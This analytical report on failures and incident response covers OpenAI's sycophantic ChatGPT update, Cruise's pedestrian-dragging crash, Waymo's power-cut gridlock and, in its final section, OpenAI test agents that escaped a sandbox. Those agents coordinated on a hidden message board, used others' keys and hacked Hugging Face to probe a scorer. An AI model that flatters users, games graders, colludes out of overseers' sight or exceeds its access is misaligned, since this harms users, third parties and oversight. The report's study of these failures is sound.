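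Under a rule that compares each version only with the previous one, five updates that each added 1.5 points would all pass, even though together they would raise the rate by 7.5 points. A provider can guard against this by also comparing each version with a fixed older one.

OpenAI had an earlier version ready to restore, but it was not necessarily a good one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company went back to a release from late March, called GG. Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback removed the worst of the sycophancy but left hundreds of millions of people with a milder form of it.

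Deployers have less control, because they can return to an earlier version only if the provider still offers it, and they may not know that anything has changed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to delusional users, tested the same API endpoint twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed.

### A harm in one conversation out of 10,000

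If an update leads to a serious harm, such as encouraging someone to act on a delusion, in one conversation out of 10,000, a trial of 5,000 conversations has a 61% chance of containing no such case, since (1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61. Reviewers who read 500 of those conversations at random have only about a 5% chance of seeing one. A single bad rating among 5,000 would change the average by 0.02 percentage points, too little to reveal the problem, and the user may well have clicked thumbs-up.

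ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If each had just one conversation a week, there would be about 71 million conversations a day, and about 7,100 of them would involve the harm. Over the three days between the end of the release and the start of the rollback, there would be about 21,000 cases.

A larger trial could catch this. Suppose the old version caused the same harm at half the rate, in one conversation out of 20,000. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5% significance test, each group needs about

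n = 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)² ≈ 470,000 conversations

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. That is less than 1% of a day's traffic in this example, so OpenAI would have had plenty of users for such a trial. The harder part is recognising the harm. A program that checked all 470,000 conversations with the new version and raised a false alarm in one out of 1,000 would flag about 470 harmless conversations along with the 47 harmful ones. Reviewers could read those in a few days, but only if somebody had decided beforehand what to look for.

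Ordinary flattery was probably far more common. A trial with a few hundred conversations would have contained many examples, but OpenAI had no measure that counted them.

### Why user approval is a poor alarm

People tend to like flattery even when it misleads them, so they have little reason to complain, whereas a false sepsis alert annoys the nurse who receives it. In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told the New York Times that these emails first drew the company's attention to the new behaviour. The people who wrote them would presumably have given ChatGPT top marks on a satisfaction survey. In the A/B test, users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

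Cheng (2026) and colleagues at Stanford studied the effects of sycophantic AI in experiments published in *Science*. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a Korean article on AI flattery, reports that people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic AI became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise, but trusted the AI more and wanted to use it again.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, however, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that people considered a model instructed to be more sycophantic slightly less useful than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. The study had 1,500 people make decisions about matters such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger, some of them after chatting with an AI model. The effects were small, and the ordinary model was already sycophantic, so users may like some agreement but dislike more.

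That could explain why OpenAI's most vocal users hated an update that the trial users had liked. Public complaints alerted OpenAI to the problem in April because the flattery was absurd enough for people to mock. A subtler version might have stayed in place for much longer. Approval ratings still help identify rude or unhelpful answers, but to detect sycophancy, a provider needs a test that does not depend on the user's opinion. For example, it could ask the model about the same bad plan twice, presenting it once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare the answers.

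### Advice that users have already followed

A rollback changes only future answers, so it does not help someone who has already sent an angry message or left a job on the model's advice. The earlier replies also remain in the chat history and become part of the restored model's input if the user continues the conversation.

Fortune (2026) reports that in the Stanford experiments, people who received a single affirming response about their bad behaviour were less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that this part of the research compared a sycophantic AI with one designed to do the opposite, so it does not show whether people would have done better without any AI. In their own study, chatting with the ordinary model moved people with opposite first inclinations closer together, even though it gave them 63% more arguments for their own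 side than against it. Their tasks did not include delusions or quarrels with friends, where a user may have more at stake in being right.

The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The withdrawn update was in general use for only a few days, so most of these cases probably involved other versions. Some families have sued OpenAI, and the company later retired GPT-4o.

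OpenAI did not mention contacting users who had received bad advice from HH in either of its explanations. When car makers recall a faulty brake, they write to the owners. A chatbot provider could similarly show a notice to everyone who had used the faulty version, explaining what was wrong and suggesting that they reconsider any important decision they had discussed with it. This would cost little, though people who had come to trust the model might ignore the notice.

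### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to consider blocking a release over behavioural problems, including problems with deception and personality, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testers, sometimes let volunteers try an update first, and announce even subtle changes. It also planned to change how it uses feedback so as to favour users' long-term satisfaction.

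OpenAI made a larger change with GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. GPT-4o scored 0.145 on a fixed set of test conversations and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. OpenAI measured these drops itself, and a model trained against one definition of sycophancy may still be sycophantic in ways the definition leaves out.

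The commercial pressure remained. Some users found GPT-5 cold. OpenAI soon made it warmer and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which describes an August 2026 update to ChatGPT's default models, shows how the company now handles conflicting test results. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policy fell from 96.7% in the previous default model to 90.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol. In experiments with real users, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm or emotional reliance. It released the model and said it would keep monitoring and investigate the disparity.

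The live experiment may deserve more trust, because the simulated conversations are deliberately difficult and OpenAI was looking for bad replies this time rather than only counting satisfied users. But live experiments can miss rare harms, which is why providers simulate such cases. The document lists tests for emotional reliance but no separate test for sycophancy, so outsiders cannot use it to check whether the improvement reported for GPT-5 has lasted.

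### Whether sycophancy has fallen

Independent measurements are less encouraging than OpenAI's figures for GPT-5. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including leading models available in September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, and there was no significant trend since 2024. Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report from November 2026, describes a Stanford study that retested 50 known quirks of language models on newer ones. Nearly half had practically vanished, but sycophancy was among three that had grown stronger.

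*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared ten models and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the most sycophantic, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4 showed low or moderate sycophancy. Many models were more sycophantic about personal conflicts than about conflicts at work.

Parikh's study of 106 models helps explain why the results disagree. He asked about choices with no right answer, such as what to name a cat. Older models tended to agree more when the user added "right?" to a statement than when the user asked a neutral question. Many newer models agreed less, with a drop of 28 percentage points for the recent GPT-5.6 Luna. When the user announced a choice of name ("I've settled on Luna") before asking the neutral question, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, including by 48 points in GPT-5.6 Luna. Sycophancy would therefore seem to have been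 eliminated if the first test were the only one used. Parikh recommends changing the wording of such tests with every release, because a model may have learned to resist only the old phrasing.

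## Robotaxis in San Francisco: planning for situations nobody tested

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself, usually with nobody at the wheel. Two companies have run large fleets of them in San Francisco: Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Each company developed its own software and operated its own cars, so it was both provider and deployer.

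A robotaxi in trouble may have only seconds to respond, whereas OpenAI took about a day to roll back its flattering ChatGPT update. The car cannot simply switch off in the middle of a junction, so it needs a fallback, such as stopping where it is, pulling over, or asking a person in a remote centre for help. On 2 October 2023, a Cruise car dragged an injured woman along the street when it pulled over without waiting for help. Waymo cars blocked traffic during a power cut on 20 December 2025 while they waited for help.

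### The crash at Fifth and Market

Cruise commissioned two reviews of the crash and published both (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told the authorities, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the car. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged their timelines and added a safety engineer's criticism. He recommends assuming that the reviews show Cruise in the best possible light, since the company was trying to win back regulators' trust.

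At about 9:29 p.m., the Cruise car, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light next to a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars set off across the junction. A woman was crossing the road on the far side against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

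| Seconds before (−) or after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to its video and audio |
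| 5.8 | Abnormal wheel readings trigger another stop |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the woman only if it had started braking by the time she landed. Attentive human drivers usually need at least 1.1 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect, so a person would probably have hit her too. Koopman, however, points out that the car had sped up from about 5 to 13 mph while she was walking through its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The software also did not treat a person stranded in the next lane as a warning sign. Exponent agrees that this lack of anticipation contributed to the crash.

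What happened next is less disputed. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

### How the software chose the wrong stop

After a collision, Cruise's software estimated what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was and how serious it was. It then determined whether the car should stay put or pull over. A frontal collision with a pedestrian should have led to an emergency stop, but the software recorded a side collision, which it treated as less severe, and ordered the car to pull over to the outermost lane.

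The software located an impact by looking up where it had been tracking objects just beforehand. It relied on lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The woman was so low and so close that the lidar sensors detected only her raised leg, pointing towards the next lane, and the software placed her at the side of the car. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout the dragging, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them as part of a person.

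A map error made things worse. The car was already in the outermost lane when it first stopped, so it didn't need to move. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software kept looking for a place to stop.

Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor collision, because a car standing in traffic can cause another crash or hold up an ambulance. But it is safe only if nobody is underneath the car. Cruise's software never checked for this directly. Instead, it relied on the type of collision to infer whether anyone was there, and the inference failed in a crash that the designers had not expected. According to Koopman, Cruise staff used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" during the investigation about tracking a pedestrian through such an impact.

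Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault, so testing for malfunctions would not have revealed the problem. The industry's vocabulary may also have encouraged overconfidence. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach after a failure. Koopman notes that the technical standard defines this only as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, which need not be the least risky option available.

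Another fallback, intended for mechanical trouble, stopped the car. Cruise ranked its cars' faults on a scale of five "degraded states". At level 1 the car could finish its shift, at level 3 it had to pull over, and at level 5 it had to stop quickly in its lane. As the woman's body resisted the car's movement, one wheel spun and another stopped rotating in step with the rest. The mismatch put the car into a degraded state and it slowed to a stop. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The fallback worked even though the software had still not detected that a person was under the car. This is useful because fallbacks are often needed when the software has misunderstood the scene.

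As another safeguard, Koopman suggests that after a collision the car should wait briefly for remote staff before moving. Cruise's remote centre in Arizona connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over. To use invented numbers, if a fleet has 1,000 collisions and each car waits 30 seconds, the cars block lanes for a little over eight hours in total. That delay seems worth accepting to prevent even one dragging, though a stationary car on a fast road might need a shorter limit.

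Koopman thinks Cruise may have designed its cars to clear the road quickly because earlier robotaxis had been intensely criticized for stalling and blocking traffic. He argues that Cruise removed its human safety drivers too early. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), he writes that a safety driver in the car could also have prevented the dragging.

### What Cruise left out

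A bystander called the emergency services two minutes after the crash. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors ever did. The company's incident team first labelled the crash a minor collision, then about two hours later upgraded it to a major one with injury. Cruise had a playbook for major incidents, but one employee told Quinn Emanuel that staff had abandoned it because it required too much manual work.

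Early news reports blamed the Cruise car for the whole accident and did not mention the Nissan. Senior staff spent much of the night trying to correct them. They showed journalists a video that ended before the dragging, and drafted a statement that wrongly said the car had stopped immediately after the impact. Remote workers had watched the car move, and a contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood, but the people drafting the statement did not know this. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer who had checked the remote centre's data told colleagues about the dragging. More than 100 employees knew before the company met officials later that day, but it did not correct what it had told the press.

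Cruise planned to show officials a 45-second video without explaining it. Its staff did not mention the dragging to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, or to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. Quinn Emanuel concluded that staff had played the full video or tried to, and that poor internet connections had probably disrupted it in three meetings. According to the DMV's suspension order, however, the footage ended at the first stop, and the department learned of the dragging from another agency (California DMV, 2023). Quinn Emanuel did not interview the officials, and a forensic check could not establish which video the DMV had seen. City transport, police and fire officials saw the full version and discussed the dragging with Cruise.

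NHTSA received a copy of the full video the same day. But a federal order on crashes involving automated driving also required Cruise to file written reports, and Cruise left the dragging out of both the first report and another one ten days after the crash. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that Cruise had intended to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" mentality. Cruise later admitted to a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to influence a federal investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office. That admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding about intent.

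### Suspension, recall and closure

The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, three weeks after the crash. Its reasons, given in *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), included the car's behaviour and Cruise's misrepresentation of safety information. Two days later Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the collision software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) states that the fault could recur when a car hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. Cruise fixed it with a software update that would have kept the car still on 2 October. Every system had the fault, some probably for up to two years.

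Cruise settled with the woman for $8 million, according to SFist (2024). The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid passenger services, fined the company $112,500. Cruise had offered $75,000, but Claims Journal (2024) reports that it paid the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld information. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million and put it under closer oversight for at least two years, with quarterly meetings and reports on software updates. In the criminal case, Cruise received a $500,000 fine and entered a three-year agreement that let prosecutors revive the charge if it broke the terms.

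The three fines came to about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of the settlement. Losing the permits did the company far more harm. Its chief executive resigned and it cut 24% of its workforce. On 10 December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis because they required considerable time and resources. Koopman argues that Cruise had to shut down its operations in 2023 mainly because it failed to disclose the dragging, and less because of the crash itself. How much this failure influenced GM's decision a year later is less certain, since robotaxis were expensive anyway.

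### The power cut of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. It affected 130,000 electricity customers at one point, and cars stood in the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). One resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos were crowding the junction outside his apartment, and that his Uber driver had to swerve between them to pick him up.

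The cars were designed to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. Sometimes a car requested confirmation from a remote worker before going ahead. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's account of the day, explains that Waymo introduced these checks out of caution when it had fewer cars, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

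Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the scale of the power cut and the number of dark traffic lights. This is plausible, as police had to direct traffic by hand and the city advised people to stay at home. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but its account leaves out how many cars got stuck and for how long, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate from it.

Eventually Waymo paused the service. It told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves so they would not add to traffic or get in the way of emergency vehicles.

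### Common-cause failure

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single event disables several things that were supposed to fail independently. Two backup pumps offer little protection against a power cut if both plug into the same socket. Waymo's remote workers were a backup for cars whose software had low confidence in what to do next, and the power cut caused this in many cars at the same time.

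Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robotaxi company has 20 remote operators who can each clear 30 requests an hour, so together they can clear 600. On an ordinary day an average of 300 requests arrive each hour, which leaves half of this capacity spare. If the requests are independent, the hourly number has a standard deviation of about √300, or 17. An hour with 600 requests would be about 17 standard deviations above the average, which would practically never happen. A manager with these figures might reduce the staff.

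Now a power cut raises the number of requests to 1,500 an hour:

growth of the backlog = 1,500 − 600 = 900 requests an hour

After two hours, 1,800 requests are waiting, and a car that joins the queue would wait three hours. If the power comes back an hour later, the backlog has reached 2,700. Once demand returns to normal, the operators can handle only 300 extra requests an hour, so they would need nine hours to clear it. In practice, many requests would lapse once the lights were working. But the real queue could also grow faster than this during the outage, because a stuck car blocks others, which may then need help too.

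The company can respond in three ways. It can bring in more operators, but it needs 50 just to keep up with new requests. If the additional 30 take an hour to arrive, the 900 requests that pile up in the meantime will stay in the queue. It can take cars off the road, but it would have to withdraw 60% of them to cut demand to 600. Or it can change the software so that cars need help less often. If they handled four out of five of these situations alone, demand would fall back to 300.

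Waymo chose mainly to change the software. It began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency procedures, work with the mayor's office on preparedness, and update its training for first responders, which more than 25,000 people had already taken. The software change should help in the next power cut, but it means the cars make more decisions without a human check. Waymo did not say in its account how many mistakes those checks had caught.

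The remedies for Cruise's crash and Waymo's power cut are compatible, even though the Cruise car should have waited for a person and the Waymo cars waited too long. Collisions are rare even in a power cut, and a wrong move after one can maim somebody. A fleet can therefore require human confirmation after every collision and put those requests at the front of the queue, while its cars deal with most dark traffic lights alone.

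### More trouble in 2026

Events other than power cuts can also affect a whole fleet. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars were involved in gridlock during San Francisco's Independence Day celebrations. Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked California's transportation secretary for statewide standards on driverless cars in emergencies and at major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Crowds and traffic caused the trouble, so information about power cuts would presumably have made little difference.

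In November the state ordered Waymo off California's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard". KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the company linked the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Waymo went further and stopped using freeways throughout the United States. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that it had been driving on them in five of its 13 areas. This was a more proportionate fallback than closing the whole service, because the cars could keep working on ordinary streets. Applying it in every state was also sensible if the same software drove all the cars, since a construction zone in Phoenix might cause the same problems as one in California.

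A storm flooded streets in San Francisco on 18 November, the day after the freeway order. Waymo said it had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet, then paused the service at around 11 a.m. (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, 2026). Several cars still got stuck and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). The smaller fleet probably limited the disruption, but Waymo knew the storm was coming and could have stopped the service before the streets flooded.

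### What the safety records cover

Waymo argues that its cars prevent injuries. By the end of 2025 they had driven more than 100 million miles fully autonomously, and the company's data show that they are much less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, contrasts this with a CNN investigation that found disruption to emergency services and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Both findings can be true, because crash statistics don't include a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine without touching anything, even if somebody dies because the engine arrives late. But if the crash figures are right, taking robotaxis off the road for every possible problem would also lead to injuries, because some passengers would travel with human drivers instead.

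Cruise also had a good record. It said the October crash was the first in which one of its cars had injured a pedestrian, after more than five million miles. By the rule of three, that record puts the rate of such injuries below one per 1.7 million miles with 95% confidence, provided the software and the roads stay the same. This is weak evidence about how often the cars would injure pedestrians, and even weaker evidence about what a car would do with a person underneath it.

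Miles driven are the wrong measure of how well a robotaxi service will handle an event that affects a whole city. The 7,000 dark traffic lights that Waymo's cars crossed in December 2025 are useful evidence about how one car handles one junction, but they are only a single test of the remote centre, because all the requests came from the same power cut. Waymo could drive another 100 million miles in normal conditions and learn little about the next power cut. It would learn more from a simulation that sends the remote centre five times its usual number of requests.

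### A contingency plan for a fleet

A contingency plan sets out in advance who will do what when normal operation fails. For the invented company with 20 remote operators, it might include these rules:

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The wait for an operator exceeds two minutes, or more than ten traffic lights fail |
| Safe state | Cars park legally, away from junctions, fire stations and hospital entrances |
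| Authority to stop | The shift supervisor can pause the fleet without asking a manager |
| Staffing | Two operators handle only collisions, and 30 more people are on call |
| Emergency services | Operators report every possible injury at once, and dispatchers have a direct line for moving cars |
| Restart | The lights work, the queue has been short for an hour, and a tenth of the fleet goes out first |

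The trigger should not depend on anyone understanding the cause. In the example, the operators clear ten requests a minute, so a two-minute wait means 20 cars in the queue. If the queue grows by 15 cars a minute, the alarm would sound after about 80 seconds, possibly before anyone knows there is a power cut. Cruise's response depended on a severity label that was wrong for the first two hours.

Stopping is the safe response for one car, but it may be dangerous when a whole fleet does it. One robotaxi waiting at a junction where the traffic lights are out is a nuisance, but five may block a fire engine. Cars also have to reach a place to park, so the company has to pause the service while traffic is still moving.

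The plan should give somebody the authority to pause the service if an accident could happen again, before anyone has established how likely that is. Senior managers have reasons to keep the service running. According to Koopman, Cruise's chief executive justified keeping the fleet on the road after the crash by calling it an extremely rare event. Koopman thinks a voluntary pause would have earned the company some credibility with regulators.

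Having enough staff helps little if they don't share information. Cruise's remote workers were contractors, and Quinn Emanuel found no indication that the company spoke to the ones who handled the car until weeks later. Koopman recommends scripted handovers, a written log and regular practice. Practice would probably also have shown that the playbook was too laborious to use. Quinn Emanuel's recommendations include putting trained investigators on the incident team, having a senior engineer and a regulatory lawyer approve every crash report, and correcting reports as new facts emerge.

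Emergency services also need a way to reach the company. At Fifth and Market, rescuers had to use the car's communication system to ask remote staff to keep it still while they freed the woman. This worked for one car, but on a day like 20 December a dispatcher needs one phone number for the whole fleet.

A restart should depend on evidence that the company has dealt with the cause. The DMV set no end date for Cruise's suspension and required the company to show that it had corrected the deficiencies. Cruise sensibly installed its updated software in a test fleet with human supervisors before any return to driverless service. But in its recall report, it measured the remedy against the crash that had already happened. The DMV was more broadly concerned with whether the cars could respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians. To address that, Cruise would also have needed to test how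 the cars responded to people beside, behind and partly under them, with some sensors blocked and errors in the map.

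## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were active inside OpenAI's research network for weeks, and this was harder to see than a Waymo car stuck in the street. A few employees noticed some of the activity, but the tests continued. Hugging Face discovered the break-in and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own models were probably responsible.

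OpenAI was testing the models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. To keep them away from real targets, it relied on a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

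The agents got out of the sandbox and into Hugging Face's systems by combining previously unknown software flaws with access keys left exposed online. They ran commands on dozens of servers and copied some internal data and four private code repositories. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

### Warnings before the break-in

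OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August with a detailed timeline. All times are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared internal service. More notes follow, and the service becomes an unauthorised message board |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through this service. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices the message board and the internet access |
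| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The service crashes. Responders find that someone has had administrator control of it |
| 6 July | A rebuilt version goes online |
| 7 July | Security tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
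| 9 July | Agents break into an application that a customer runs on Modal, a cloud platform |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Measured from the Hugging Face break-in on 11 July, OpenAI took eight days to detect that something was wrong. But one of its teams had noticed the agents' escape on 26 May almost immediately, and 54 days passed from then before anyone began shutting ExploitGym down. The longer delay was more harmful because 46 of those days came before the break-in.

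Agents had used Hugging Face without permission in May. On 13 May, one used somebody else's exposed key to look for a file there, and on 26 May others created a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that these actions led to the July break-in, but they were an early sign that agents would use other people's accounts to complete a task.

### Why the warnings did not reach the responders

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. A different team had seen both in late May. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signs.

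This explanation is incomplete. On-call staff had already traced an alert to the message board on 27 June, so at least two groups had come across it by the time of the outage. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff thought the run could continue. ExploitGym is a hacking test, so they may have taken an alert about hacking as a sign that the test was working. *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises the company for giving essentially no account of its employees' reasoning. The omission is serious because the decision of 27 June was probably the best chance to prevent the break-in.

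OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour may not fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents. A security team mostly looks for human intruders, while researchers who train models often see odd behaviour and may regard it as a training problem. Without a rule on which team handles an agent that gets onto the internet, each can reasonably assume that the other is responsible.

Spreading the evidence across teams also makes each piece look weaker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff start out thinking there is a 1% chance that agents are seriously out of control. They then get three independent warnings, each five times as likely if the agents are out of control as if they are not. The odds after n warnings are

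odds = (1 / 99) × 5ⁿ

A team that sees one warning should put the chance at about 5% and may well let the test continue. Someone who sees all three should put it at 56%.

### Restoring the service on 6 July

OpenAI opened a security incident at 19:50 on 5 July and had a rebuilt service online within five and a half hours. Its staff removed the login that agents had been sharing, blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator control, and reported it to the software's maker, JFrog. As a response to an outage, this was fast and competent.

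The rebuild did not remove the reasons for the agents' behaviour. They were still under pressure to solve tasks that might be impossible, and they still had access to a shared service with other flaws. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, 47 hours after the rebuild and about a day after the tests resumed. The rebuild had also wiped the message board, the most visible sign of the problem, but agents could still start a new one.

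A service is restored when it works again. To understand a failure, staff have to explain why it happened and predict what would make it happen again. On 6 July, one useful question would have been what the agents were trying to do with administrator control. OpenAI found part of the answer later. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Per task, an unsolved one was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

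(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Before restarting, OpenAI could have used this information to remove those tasks or give agents an acceptable way to give up. Either change would have left the software's flaws in place but reduced the agents' incentive to look for them.

### From the alert to the shutdown

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. By 20 July, Hugging Face's investigators had found the internet address of OpenAI's shared service. If the two companies had compared technical details on 17 July, they might have linked the incident to OpenAI up to three days earlier, although OpenAI had no particular reason to suspect its own models then.

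A security tool raised the alert on 19 July after detecting unusual use of accounts linked to the shared service. OpenAI began stopping the tests 5 hours and 34 minutes later. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of a cluster of computers. OpenAI reported that all work with this family of models had been shut down by 23 July. It then stopped all training and use of the main research model on 25 July, and found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

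### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, moved staff to security and safety work, and tightened the isolation of its test environments. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

The changes to detection rely on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads the text a model produces while working through a problem. OpenAI already used such monitors on much of its internal work, but not on these tests. It now requires them for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. Monitoring has to be automated because the agents posted more than 500 messages and files an hour on average.

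The system pages staff at any hour for the most severe alerts. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If this rule had applied to the alert of 19 July, the tests would have stopped by 12:33, about two hours before agents read the secrets. OpenAI is also writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

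The 30-minute rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, which is right when nobody understands what is happening. It might not have changed the decision of 27 June, though. That alert was genuine and staff had correctly identified its source, but they wrongly considered the activity tolerable. The rules on escalation will therefore probably matter more than the time limit.

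OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But the company improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the result is little evidence of how well they would detect an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour.

### The investigation by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that research the risks of advanced AI, to study the agents' behaviour. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and gives an unusually frank account of the limits of their work.

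METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board to share more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. It also found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many already had a way to produce the answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. This finding corrected OpenAI's (2026) announcement of 21 July that the models broke in to obtain test solutions. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have been enough to prevent the attack.

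The investigators depended on OpenAI for their evidence. The company set the period they could study, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. It could remove non-public information from their report, and it allowed them to quote only thirty excerpts of the models' reasoning. They stated that they had disclosed in the report any removal important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Its staff acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators had influenced some of their judgement calls.

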